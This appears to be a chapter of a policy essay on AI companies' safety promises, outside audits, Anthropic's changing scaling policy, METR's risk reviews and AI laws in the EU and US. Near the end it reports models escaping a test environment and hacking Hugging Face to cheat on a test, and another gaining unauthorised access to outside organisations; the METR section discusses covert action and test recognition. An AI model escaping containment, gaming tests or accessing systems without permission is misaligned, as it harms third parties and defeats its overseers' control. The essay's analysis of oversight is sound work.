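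The contract was too small to explain the government's influence. It was worth at most $200 million, less than 1% of OpenAI's revenue target for 2026 and less than the $600 million a year that 2.5 million paying subscribers would spend. The government could also make threats that no ordinary customer can. According to Amodei, officials threatened to use the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over industry, to force Anthropic to remove its safeguards.

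Anthropic kept both restrictions and received the formal supply-chain designation on 4 March. Amodei (2026) said in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that the designation covered only work done directly under Defense Department contracts, so most customers could keep using Claude. That limited the commercial damage, and Claude's new subscribers may have offset some of it. Consumers therefore probably made it easier for Anthropic to keep its restrictions, although the company had announced its refusal before most of them subscribed.

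The courts took much longer than the market to respond. In August 2026 a federal judge in California found that the Pentagon's action was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*, 2026). On 25 September an appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the Pentagon on a parallel designation under a different rule. The Pentagon could therefore continue to remove Claude from its systems and bar its use in defence work (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026).

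Competition among AI companies helped the Pentagon as well as consumers. Users who disliked OpenAI's contract could move to Claude within minutes, and the Pentagon, which disliked Anthropic's restrictions, had an agreement with another supplier within hours. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton School told Nolan that the companies could have stood together but instead let the administration "play them off against one another". OpenAI says it asked the Pentagon to offer every AI company the terms OpenAI had accepted, which might have made this harder to do.

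## Audits of what companies promised

People who switch chatbots rarely check whether either company keeps its safety promises. Researchers and non-profit organisations do most of the checking, usually as outsiders relying on whatever the companies publish.

### How an outside audit works

An auditor first writes a rubric, which breaks a promise into questions that someone outside the company can answer. Suppose a chatbot maker has promised that independent experts will test every major model. The auditor might ask whether outsiders tested the latest model, whether they did so before its release, and whether the company published their results. If the company's website shows that a named laboratory tested the model a month before release but gives no results, the company scores two out of three, or 67%.

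The score depends heavily on which questions the auditor asks. The company never promised to publish anything, so it could object to the last question, and without that question the same conduct would score 100%. The auditor must also decide how to score a question when the company has published no evidence. Giving no points is harsh on a company that did the work privately, but the alternative would let companies raise their scores by publishing less.

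### The White House commitments

In 2023, fifteen companies promised the White House that they would test models for dangerous abilities, share information about risks, secure unreleased models, reward people who report flaws, mark AI-generated sound and images, report on capabilities and safety, study risks to society, and help with problems such as climate change. Apple made the same eight promises in July 2024.

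*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* scored companies on 30 yes-or-no indicators drawn from these promises, using documents that each company had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator and agreed on 75.6%, compared with about half if they had tossed coins. Vague wording caused many of the disagreements. For example, companies had promised to empower their trust and safety teams without saying what this involved. To get credit, a company had to name such a team and show that it had adequate resources or authority, which only Google and Inflection did.

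The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83.3%, and Apple came last with 13.3%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, took the top six places.

Companies whose models produce no sound or images automatically passed the commitment on marking such content, which helped raise that commitment's average score to 92%. Excluding it, the overall average would be about 47%.

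Companies did worst on securing model weights, the learned numbers that make a model work. A thief who copies them can run the model without the company's safeguards. The average score was 17%, and eleven companies scored zero. The average counts Palantir as zero, but the study's results table gives Palantir full marks, which would raise the average to 23%. The researchers acknowledge that companies have a good reason to keep security details private, but point out that at least one company had published enough to satisfy each indicator.

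All sixteen companies reported what their models can do, which the researchers attribute to market forces. Customers want to know about capabilities, whereas much of the danger from stolen weights falls on people who aren't customers. Economic theory would therefore predict that companies disclose more about capabilities than about security, though secrecy about security probably explains part of the difference.

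### Twelve safety frameworks

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, a non-profit that studies AI risk management, assessed the twelve frontier safety frameworks that companies had published since the Seoul summit. Six other companies, including Mistral and Zhipu AI, had promised a framework but had not published one.

Unlike the White House audit, this one assessed only what the documents commit companies to do. The team scored each framework from 0% to 100% on 65 criteria, many of them adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Firm commitments ("we will") scored higher than tentative ones ("we may consider"). The criteria fall into four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing them, reducing them, and deciding who is responsible. Anthropic scored 26%, 21%, 41% and 49% in these areas, which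 gave it the highest overall score, 34%. OpenAI got 33%, Cohere came last with 8%, and the median was 18%.

Stelling and colleagues describe their standard as aspirational, so Anthropic's score of 34% does not measure how safe it is compared with an airline. Their more practical benchmark is 54%, three times the median, which a company would score if it copied the best existing provision on every criterion.

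The frameworks were particularly weak on details an outsider would need to detect a breach. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, often because it used words such as "severe" without saying how to measure them. None promised to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference.

A company can also make a promise and ignore it. xAI committed in its framework to share evaluation results, then released Grok 4 without a model card, the document that normally contains them. Its draft framework also set specific capability thresholds. Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded those for cyber capabilities, and the final framework, published in August, omitted the thresholds.

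### Nine companies, none above C+

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers companies' conduct as well as their documents. The institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, collected evidence on 37 indicators up to 3 June 2026. Seven outside experts then gave letter grades in the areas they knew best, and the institute averaged the grades.

Anthropic got a C+ with 2.66 points; a B− requires 2.7. OpenAI and Google DeepMind got a C, Meta a D+, and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) and Alibaba Cloud a D−. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. No company got higher than a D+ for its preparations for AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. Two years after Seoul, the institute was still urging Mistral and Z.ai to publish a full safety framework.

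Four companies appear in all three audits:

| Company | White House indicators met | SaferAI framework score | AI Safety Index grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% | C+ |
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% | C |
| Google (DeepMind) | 77% | 20% | C |
| Meta | 67% | 21% | D+ |

OpenAI's scores of 83% and 33% are compatible because the first measures whether it published some evidence of acting on each promise, while the second measures how completely its framework meets a demanding standard. All three audits put Anthropic and OpenAI in the top two. The audits differ on Google DeepMind and Meta, partly because Meta's framework describes its risk scenarios and monitoring in more detail, while Google DeepMind's relies more on phrases such as "if deemed necessary".

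### What the scores leave out

Auditors who use public documents depend on companies to report accurately, and the Future of Life Institute says it has to assume they do. But a company may break a promise without knowing it. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Outsiders could not have found the gap in public documents because Anthropic had missed it too.

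The scores can't show whether a promise changed a company's conduct. Companies that signed the White House commitments in July 2023 averaged 69%, compared with 45% for those that signed two months later. The researchers suspect that the early signatories were doing more of what they promised before they signed. A better test would compare each company's conduct before and after it signed, but auditors would need records of what companies did before anyone was checking.

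Graders have biases too. SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company, and then ranked it third. Stelling and colleagues disclose this connection. The Future of Life Institute gives credit for answering its own survey and for endorsing a 2025 call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is scientific consensus that it is safe. These are two of ten indicators in one of six areas, so they would account for only about 3% of the overall grade if indicators and areas were weighted equally.

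The survey may matter more than that, because the answers also give reviewers evidence on other indicators. The five companies that responded took the top five places. xAI, which had always responded before, didn't this time and fell from fourth place to seventh. The most open companies may also be the most careful, but the index can't separate openness from care. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so readers can't tell whether one harsh reviewer lowered a company's score.

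### The rise of Anthropic's pause promise

Tracing a single promise over time can reveal what a score leaves out. In September 2023 Anthropic published the first frontier safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, which set out levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each would require. Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if a model was about to reach a level before the safeguards for that level were ready.

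In a post reviewing the policy's first two and a half years, Anthropic (2026) credits it with pushing the company to build its weapons classifiers, which it activated in May 2025 as part of its ASL-3 safeguards. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the policy's first version, and some companies later introduced similar classifiers. California, New York and the European Union then drew on such frameworks when they wrote rules for frontier developers.

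This is the best case for voluntary commitments, because one company tried an idea, competitors copied it, and legislators had a working example to start from. Anthropic has an interest in this account, but the order of events supports it. Outside testing grew in the same period. OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute, a government body, examine their models directly.

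Anthropic also fell short of its policy in small ways. According to its log of policy changes (Anthropic, 2026), in the policy's first year it finished one round of tests three days after a three-month deadline, and some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. The company judged the risk minimal and extended the deadline to six months in the next version of the policy. In May 2025, the month it activated the ASL-3 safeguards, Anthropic also removed protection against sophisticated insiders from their security standard.

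Anthropic's promise to pause was always conditional. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund of the research organisation GovAI, traces an escape clause through the policy's earlier versions. The first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second, from October 2024, let Anthropic lower its safeguards whenever another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic said that it would also press the US government to regulate in that case.

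### Why Anthropic dropped it

Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, no longer contained the promise. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes the change to a collective action problem. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic said this situation had not yet arisen but seemed likely enough to prepare for.

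Anthropic gave other reasons in the accompanying post. Tests often could not settle whether a model had crossed a threshold. Anthropic's models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, but this didn't prove that they could help someone make a weapon. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available before the trials ended. Governments had acted more slowly than Anthropic had hoped, and some of the safeguards it expected to need might be impossible for one company to build alone.

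Williams and Freund add that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because admitting it would trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. A company that doesn't face those consequences may describe its risks more honestly.

The collective-action argument has some theoretical support. In Gan's model of three racing laboratories, much of the benefit of slowing down disappears if only one does it. But every developer can make the same argument, since each can regard itself as more responsible than the company that would overtake it. The argument also serves the developer's commercial interest, so outsiders have reason to want more evidence than the developer's own judgement.

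### What replaced the promise

Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and turned many of the more demanding ones into recommendations for the whole industry. It also introduced a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of nonbinding safety goals, and Risk Reports, which assess the dangers of its models every three to six months. These reports cover some models that Anthropic uses only internally, which customers would otherwise know little about.

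Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model until it can make a strong case for safety, but only while it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. If competitors have one, Anthropic promises to delay as needed to match their safeguards, provided it has strong evidence that all of them can make a strong case for safety.

The obligation in Anthropic's policy to match other companies resembles the pledges modelled by Han and colleagues, which bind a company only if its rival also agrees. But in their model, a company that breaks its pledge can be punished, and each side knows whether the other has agreed. Under Anthropic's policy, one careless competitor removes the obligation, and Anthropic decides whether the evidence is strong enough.

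Williams and Freund at first disliked the new version but came to see it more favourably. They had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they prefer an honest account of its limits to a promise it would not keep. They also value the new reports. Still, they think dropping the promise to pause makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, because breaking it would have attracted scrutiny from the public and perhaps from regulators. They worry that other companies will weaken their commitments without adding similar reports. They also argue that if only regulation can solve the collective action problem, Anthropic should campaign harder for it.

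Critics see a broken promise. Anthropic had let people believe that the commitment was binding, and Williams and Freund report that some of them no longer trust its other commitments. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute called such retreats by leading companies a "moving goalpost". A deeper objection is that if a company can repeal a promise whenever its leaders decide that keeping it would be a mistake, their opinion at the time determines whether it pauses, and the promise adds little.

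The defence and the criticism can both be right. Anthropic did not break the promise in the narrow sense, because it changed the policy before saying that a pause was due. But that also means the promise was never tested in the situation people valued it for. The outcome fits the economic prediction that companies keep promises that do little harm to their business. Anthropic kept safeguards it had built at what it called reasonable cost, and dropped a commitment that might have forced it to pause.

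The company's six-week training delay in November 2026 shows that a company can hold back without having promised to. Under the old policy, however, outsiders could have pointed to a public commitment if it had refused to delay.

### Four versions in 91 days

Anthropic revised the new policy three times in the following three months:

| Version | Effective date in 2026 | Main change |
|---|---|---|
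| 3.0 | 24 February | Dropped the pause promise; added Roadmaps and Risk Reports |
| 3.1 | 2 April | Clarified the threshold for AI that speeds up AI research; confirmed that Anthropic may still pause |
| 3.2 | 29 April | Gave an oversight body power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers |
| 3.3 | 26 May | Revised the threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons |

Version 3.2 made the policy stronger by giving new powers to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees Anthropic from outside its board of directors. Version 3.1 is harder to judge. Readers had asked whether AI would cross the research threshold by doubling researchers' productivity or by doubling the pace of progress in AI capabilities. Anthropic chose the second, which is probably harder to reach because progress also depends on computing power, but said the update did not significantly change the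 policy's substance. Anthropic described the new weapons threshold in version 3.3 as a better match for the danger. An outsider would have to compare the old and new texts to see whether the threshold became stricter.

A legislature could hardly have made three rounds of corrections in that time. But a company can also remove an outside check a month after adding it. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened their frameworks without a clear explanation, and that readers without a change log can't easily tell a sensible correction from a retreat. Anthropic helps readers by publishing its changes and marked-up copies of many versions.

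### Promises that depend on rivals

Other companies had also made their safeguards depend on competitors. OpenAI's 2025 framework allows it to relax a safeguard if another developer releases a similarly dangerous model without one. OpenAI must first confirm the release and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework has a looser condition. The company's adoption of the listed protections may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones.

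Stelling and colleagues note that Meta and OpenAI both look for "net new" risks. Meta includes this test in its definition of risk. Under the test, a model that helps someone carry out an attack may not count as a risk if existing tools would have helped just as much.

OpenAI's clause is the easiest of these to check because the company has to say when it uses the clause. Google DeepMind's wording gives outsiders no clear event to look for. Under Meta's test, a company may never need an exception, because the risk falls outside the framework from the start.

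Measuring risk against competitors can lower standards for everyone. Suppose one company releases a chatbot that gives some help with making a toxin. A second company can argue that its chatbot, which gives slightly more help, adds almost nothing to the danger. The first can use the same argument for its next model. Each step looks small, but after ten steps the chatbots may be far more dangerous than anything either company would have released at the start.

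According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause unilaterally by mid-2026. Anthropic, OpenAI and the chief executive of Google DeepMind have expressed support for the option of a joint slowdown or pause. But the institute found that every such proposal required several companies in several countries to stop at the same time, and that no company had committed to going first.

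### Inspection by invitation

Some companies show outsiders evidence that they do not publish. The best-documented case is Anthropic's work with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. This work began with METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), for which Anthropic shared unredacted drafts. In early 2026, Google, Meta and OpenAI joined Anthropic in a pilot study of the risks from AI agents working inside the companies, described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

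Reviews of this kind can change what a company publishes. METR (2026) examined part of Anthropic's February Risk Report, then issued an updated review and said it expected Anthropic to make similar changes to the public report.

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) argued that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment, meaning the pursuit of goals their developers did not intend. Among other things, Anthropic claimed that its models were unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly and that its safeguards would probably limit the damage if the models tried. It also listed weaknesses in its own case, including the possibility that models recognise tests more often than it believes.

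Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's assessment on 20 October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They had less confidence in Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. The models are improving quickly, so their limited ability may not keep the risk low for long.

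The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as "relatively lightweight". They could judge whether the evidence supported the conclusion, but could not independently confirm the evidence. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or remove parts of it, but did neither. The internal version included examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public, and these led the reviewers to think that its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

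METR has since gained more access. On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR staff could use its internal systems almost as freely as its own risk team, and that Anthropic could not veto METR's publishing its risk analysis, according to 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 5 November 2026, drew on extensive private data. METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. An auditor with only public documents would have had much less basis for raising this possibility.

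Readers still have to take much of METR's reasoning on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) leaves out most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic removed that evidence, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and to say that Anthropic had removed material.

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR's reviews cannot restrain Anthropic because METR has too few staff, some of them have close social ties to employees of AI companies, and it shares a building with people who work at AI laboratories. An accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit. METR discloses these ties, and it criticised Anthropic publicly in its October and November reviews. But its access depends on Anthropic's consent, and it cannot stop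 a release. Under the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's chief executive and another company officer decide whether a risk assessment is good enough to proceed.

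## The record of AI laws: speed, compliance and enforcement

METR can publish its doubts about an AI model, but it cannot keep the model off the market. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, has had the power to do so since 2 August 2026, more than five years after it proposed the law granting that power.

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act that the European Commission proposed in April 2021 regulated AI mainly by use. It would ban a few uses, such as social scoring by governments, and impose strict duties on "high-risk" ones, such as sorting job applications. It had no specific rules for general-purpose models. ChatGPT came out 19 months later, and the European Parliament and the member states added such rules before agreeing on the law in December 2023.

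Under the final Act, the maker of a high-risk system must manage its risks, check its training data for bias, keep records and make sure a person can oversee it. The maker of a general-purpose model must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If the model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, its maker must also test it for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents.

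A company that engages in a banned practice risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For breaches of most other duties, including those for general-purpose models, the maximum is €15 million or 3%. A company with revenue of $30 billion, OpenAI's target for 2026, could therefore owe up to $900 million for such a breach. If it had 10 million subscribers and left out the $3-a-month monitor from the earlier example, it would save $360 million a year. A single maximum fine would then deter it only if the chance of paying exceeded 40%.

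The duties apply in stages:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April 2021 | The Commission proposes the Act |
| August 2024 | The Act enters into force |
| February 2025 | The first bans apply |
| August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models apply |
| July 2026 | An amendment, the Digital Omnibus, enters into force |
| August 2026 | The Commission can enforce the duties for general-purpose models |
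| December 2027 | Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems apply (originally August 2026) |
| August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI inside regulated products apply (originally August 2027) |

The Commission proposed the delays in November 2025, partly because the technical standards meant to guide companies were late. Member states had until August 2025 to tell the Commission which national authority would be the contact point for enforcement, but only eight of the 27 had done so by March 2026, according to the Chinese news report *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026).

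Companies had also complained about the cost of complying. In its 2021 proposal, the Commission estimated this at €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system worth €170,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 to check compliance, or between 5% and 9% of the system's price in total. These are forecasts by the body that wanted the law, and nobody will know the real cost until the duties apply. But the delay means that a job applicant rejected by a biased system in early 2027 will have to rely on older laws against discrimination.

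### Three American states

California was quicker. Legislators introduced SB 53 in January 2025, Governor Gavin Newsom signed it that September, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. However, Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill in 2024, so the whole effort took nearly two years.

SB 53 places its heaviest duties on frontier model developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework and regularly send the state a summary of any catastrophic risks from models they use internally. Developers must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law protects employees who report dangers. Only the state's attorney general can seek penalties, of up to $1 million per violation.

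New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It also applies to large developers with revenue above $500 million and requires them to publish frameworks, but it gives them only 72 hours to report an incident, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The version that legislators passed in June 2025 set the maximum fine for a first violation at $10 million, which the governor and legislators later reduced to $1 million. Technology companies had lobbied against the bill, though the reduction also brought the fine into line with California's.

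Illinois's SB 315 takes effect on the same day. From 2028 it will require large frontier developers to undergo an annual independent audit, which no other state does, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

The American fines are small for companies of this size. A company with revenue of $30 billion a year takes in $1 million in about 18 minutes. The company that left out the monitor would save $30 million in a month, so a single $1 million fine would not deter it even if it were certain to pay. The fines alone give a large developer little reason to comply, though repeated violations could cost more and a company may fear the publicity of a state lawsuit.

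Critics of AI regulation often argue that it entrenches large firms, because they can spread the cost of compliance over more customers. The revenue thresholds in these state laws largely avoid this problem for frontier developers. The argument applies better to the EU's high-risk duties, which also cover small companies that sell hiring software. A study for the Commission's impact assessment estimated that setting up the required quality management system from scratch would cost a company €193,000 to €330,000. That is 6% to 11% of a year's revenue for a company with sales of €3 million, but a negligible share for OpenAI. The Act caps fines at a lower level for small companies, but this doesn't reduce their compliance costs.

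### Measuring the lag

AI can change a great deal before a rule applies. METR measures a model's progress by its time horizon, the number of hours a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026), METR reported that time horizons on its tasks, which are mostly software, were doubling about every 3.6 months.

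The EU's amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, and the first postponed duties apply from 2 December 2027, about 16.2 months later. If the time horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will double 4.5 times in that period, growing about 23-fold. METR put the best public models at up to 27 hours in November 2026. At the same rate, they would reach roughly 300 hours, or more than seven working weeks, by the time the duties apply. The duties for AI inside regulated products apply eight months later, when the time horizon would be about 100 times what it was when the amendment entered into force.

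The trend may not last, and AI's ability to complete longer software tasks doesn't make every rule obsolete. The high-risk duties apply to uses such as hiring and lending. A person should be able to overrule a hiring system whether it can work alone for an hour or a month, although overseeing it may become harder. The postponement also left the duties for general-purpose models in place, so the most capable systems remain regulated.

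Technical details go out of date faster. A model trained with fewer than 10²⁵ calculations may become as dangerous as those above the threshold are today, because developers keep finding ways to get more from the same computing power. The Act lets the Commission change the threshold without a new law and designate individual models below it, but these powers help only if officials notice that such models have become dangerous.

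Legislators can also act too soon. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which early action can entrench measures that don't work, while waiting for conclusive evidence leaves people exposed. The AI Act illustrates both problems. The Commission wrote its proposal before chatbots became popular, so Parliament and the member states had to add rules for the underlying models during negotiations.

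### Two faster responses

The amendment that postponed the high-risk duties also banned AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent, often called nudification apps, and systems that make child sexual abuse material. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026, just over four months after the amendment entered into force and about eleven months after users of xAI's chatbot Grok made large numbers of sexualised images of real people around the start of the year.

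Legislators could move quickly partly because they were already amending the Act and partly because the ban was simple. Companies need a technical standard to know how to manage risk in a hiring system, but they can understand a ban on using AI to undress strangers in images without one. The ban also protects people who are not customers, such as the classmate in the earlier example. It is too new to have an enforcement record.

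Italy's privacy authority was able to act against OpenAI under the EU's existing privacy law. On 20 March 2023 a bug in ChatGPT exposed some users' conversation titles and payment details. Ten days later the authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data. It objected that OpenAI had no clear legal basis for collecting personal data to train its models, had not told people about the collection and did not check users' ages. OpenAI closed ChatGPT to users in Italy and reopened it on 28 April, after adding a privacy notice, a form for objecting to the use of personal data in training, and an age confirmation.

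This is the strongest evidence that regulation can be fast. The authority already had the staff and legal powers, and it could use them without proving that anyone had suffered lasting harm. However, privacy law would not have let it order a test of whether a model could help with biological weapons. The punishment also took much longer than the order. The authority announced a €15 million fine in December 2024, 21 months after the leak, and OpenAI challenged it.

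The Italian case also bears on the objection that strict rules will drive AI companies abroad. OpenAI was already abroad, and moving its offices would not have helped because the order applied to the data of people in Italy. The AI Act likewise covers foreign companies that supply AI to the European market, as 高 explains. A company can avoid such a law only by giving up the customers it covers, as OpenAI did in Italy for about four weeks before making changes to get them back.

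A more realistic concern is that residents will lose access to useful products. In 2024 Meta withheld some of its new models from the EU, blaming unpredictable regulation. A small country would have less bargaining power than the EU, since a company might rather lose its customers there than change a product it sells worldwide.

### New York City's hiring law

Few AI laws are old enough for researchers to study whether companies obey them. New York City's Local Law 144 is the best-studied exception. The city enacted it in December 2021 and began enforcing it on 5 July 2023, after two delays. It covers software that helps employers choose whom to hire or promote. An employer that uses such software must have an independent auditor check it every year for bias by race and sex, post a summary of the results on its website, and notify applicants.

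The audit's main measure is the impact ratio. If 100 men and 100 women apply for a job and the software advances 50 men and 40 women, the selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4, so the impact ratio for women is 0.4/0.5, or 0.8. Under a rule of thumb in American employment law, a ratio below 0.8 is a sign of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 requires employers to publish the ratio but sets no minimum.

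In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) tested whether applicants could find this information. They trained 155 students at Cornell University to act as job seekers and search the websites and job listings of 391 employers in October and November 2023. The students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer. The researchers then checked the students' findings and asked the employers whether anything was missing.

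Among the 391 employers, they found audit reports from 18 and notices to applicants from 13. Eleven had posted both. Some employers had no New York vacancies at the time, which might explain a missing notice. But of the 267 that had vacancies, only 14 had posted an audit and 12 a notice.

These numbers are consistent with widespread violations but don't prove them. An employer with no audit on its website may not use such software, may use it but believe the law doesn't cover it, or may have commissioned an audit and kept it private. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which outsiders can count the employers that comply but cannot tell how many of the others are breaking the law.

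The cause is the law's definition of the software it covers. A tool counts only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Suppose two banks use the same program to rank applicants. The bank that gives the ranking more weight than anything else needs an audit, but the one that says it weighs the ranking and the interview equally doesn't need one. Applicants cannot see how either bank decides, and the law provides no formal way to challenge a bank's view of its own process.

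Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One employer had published an audit but argued in a disclaimer that the law did not cover its tool.

Even the published audits may give too favourable a picture. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in them were below 0.8. But in a companion study, people in the auditing industry said many tools on the market, perhaps most, would fall below that level. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then did not publish it.

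An employer might have a good financial reason to hide an audit result, because the penalty can be lower than the expected cost of publishing it. Under Local Law 144, the employer risks up to $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation. Publishing a ratio of 0.7 would give applicants and the federal government evidence for a discrimination suit that could cost far more. Protecting employers from liability for what they disclose would remove this incentive, but would also weaken the position of applicants who had suffered discrimination. Wright and colleagues suggest other changes, including a common repository for audits and a definition based on what the software does, regardless of how the employer says it is used.

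The study mostly covered employers that hire Cornell graduates, so it may not represent workplaces such as warehouses and restaurants. It also took place when the law had been in force for less than five months and employers were still looking for auditors in a new industry.

Later evidence supports this. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) searched for more than a year and found 116 audits published by early November 2024. These covered only about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, nearly all of which use software to track job applicants. Some employers had replaced an old audit with a new one at the same web address, erasing the record of what had changed.

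Gerchick and colleagues also show that missing data could hide a low impact ratio. Suppose that in the example above the software also rejected another 20 women, who had not stated their sex. The true selection rate for women would then be 40 out of 120, or 0.33, and the impact ratio would be 0.67 instead of the published 0.8.

The law did change some behaviour. One employer told the Cornell team that it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York in order to comply. Whether this helped applicants is unclear, because human recruiters can be biased too and the law requires no audit of them.

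### How the city enforced it

New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection is responsible for enforcing the law. The state comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, reviewed the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025 and found its enforcement system "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

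The department relied mainly on complaints, but when the comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's hotline, operators sent 75% of them to the wrong place. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to complain to the employer they were accusing. Applicants who don't know that software rejected them also have no reason to call, so a lack of complaints is weak evidence that employers are obeying the law.

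The department had also reviewed 32 companies that had made some effort to comply by publishing audits, and found one problem. The comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, in areas such as the auditor's independence and the data used. The city's technology office could have helped with the reviews, but the department rarely asked.

It is unclear how far the department could have gone on its own initiative. Wright and colleagues say the law gave it no power to investigate proactively, while the comptroller found that the law allowed proactive enforcement and that the department rarely used it. Both may be partly right, because officials need no special power to read a company's website but may need one to demand its internal records.

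The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and that limited resources had led it to rely on complaints. It accepted 10 of the comptroller's 13 recommendations and part of another. It declined to study why it received so few complaints or to set up a process for finding violations without them.

Enforcement may be getting tougher. The department has since gained funding and staff, and its new commissioner, Sam Levine, has brought a more aggressive approach from the Federal Trade Commission, according to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026). But for its first two years the law largely let employers choose whether to comply, much as a voluntary commitment would have.

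Frontier AI laws avoid part of this problem because it is easier to establish whether a developer has revenue above $500 million than whether a recruiter gives one score more weight than another. But a court may still have to decide whether a company's testing was adequate, which requires as much judgement as anything in the New York law.

### What the EU has done since August

The AI Act's enforcement powers took effect just after an incident that seemed like a good test of them. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment, reached the internet through an unknown software flaw, and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Stan (2026) explains in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the models did this to cheat on the test. Anthropic later said that one of its models had gained unauthorised access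 to three outside organisations during testing.

The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to makers of general-purpose models on 24 August, three weeks after its powers took effect, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, warned that "in extreme cases" the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) notes that the Commission had not previously raised a recall in connection with specific incidents.

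The AI Office sent formal requests to OpenAI and Anthropic after judging the documents they had provided voluntarily to be insufficient, as Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. Regulation has a clear advantage over a voluntary commitment here, because a company can decline to answer METR, whereas the Act allows the Commission to fine a company that ignores a formal request or gives a misleading answer.

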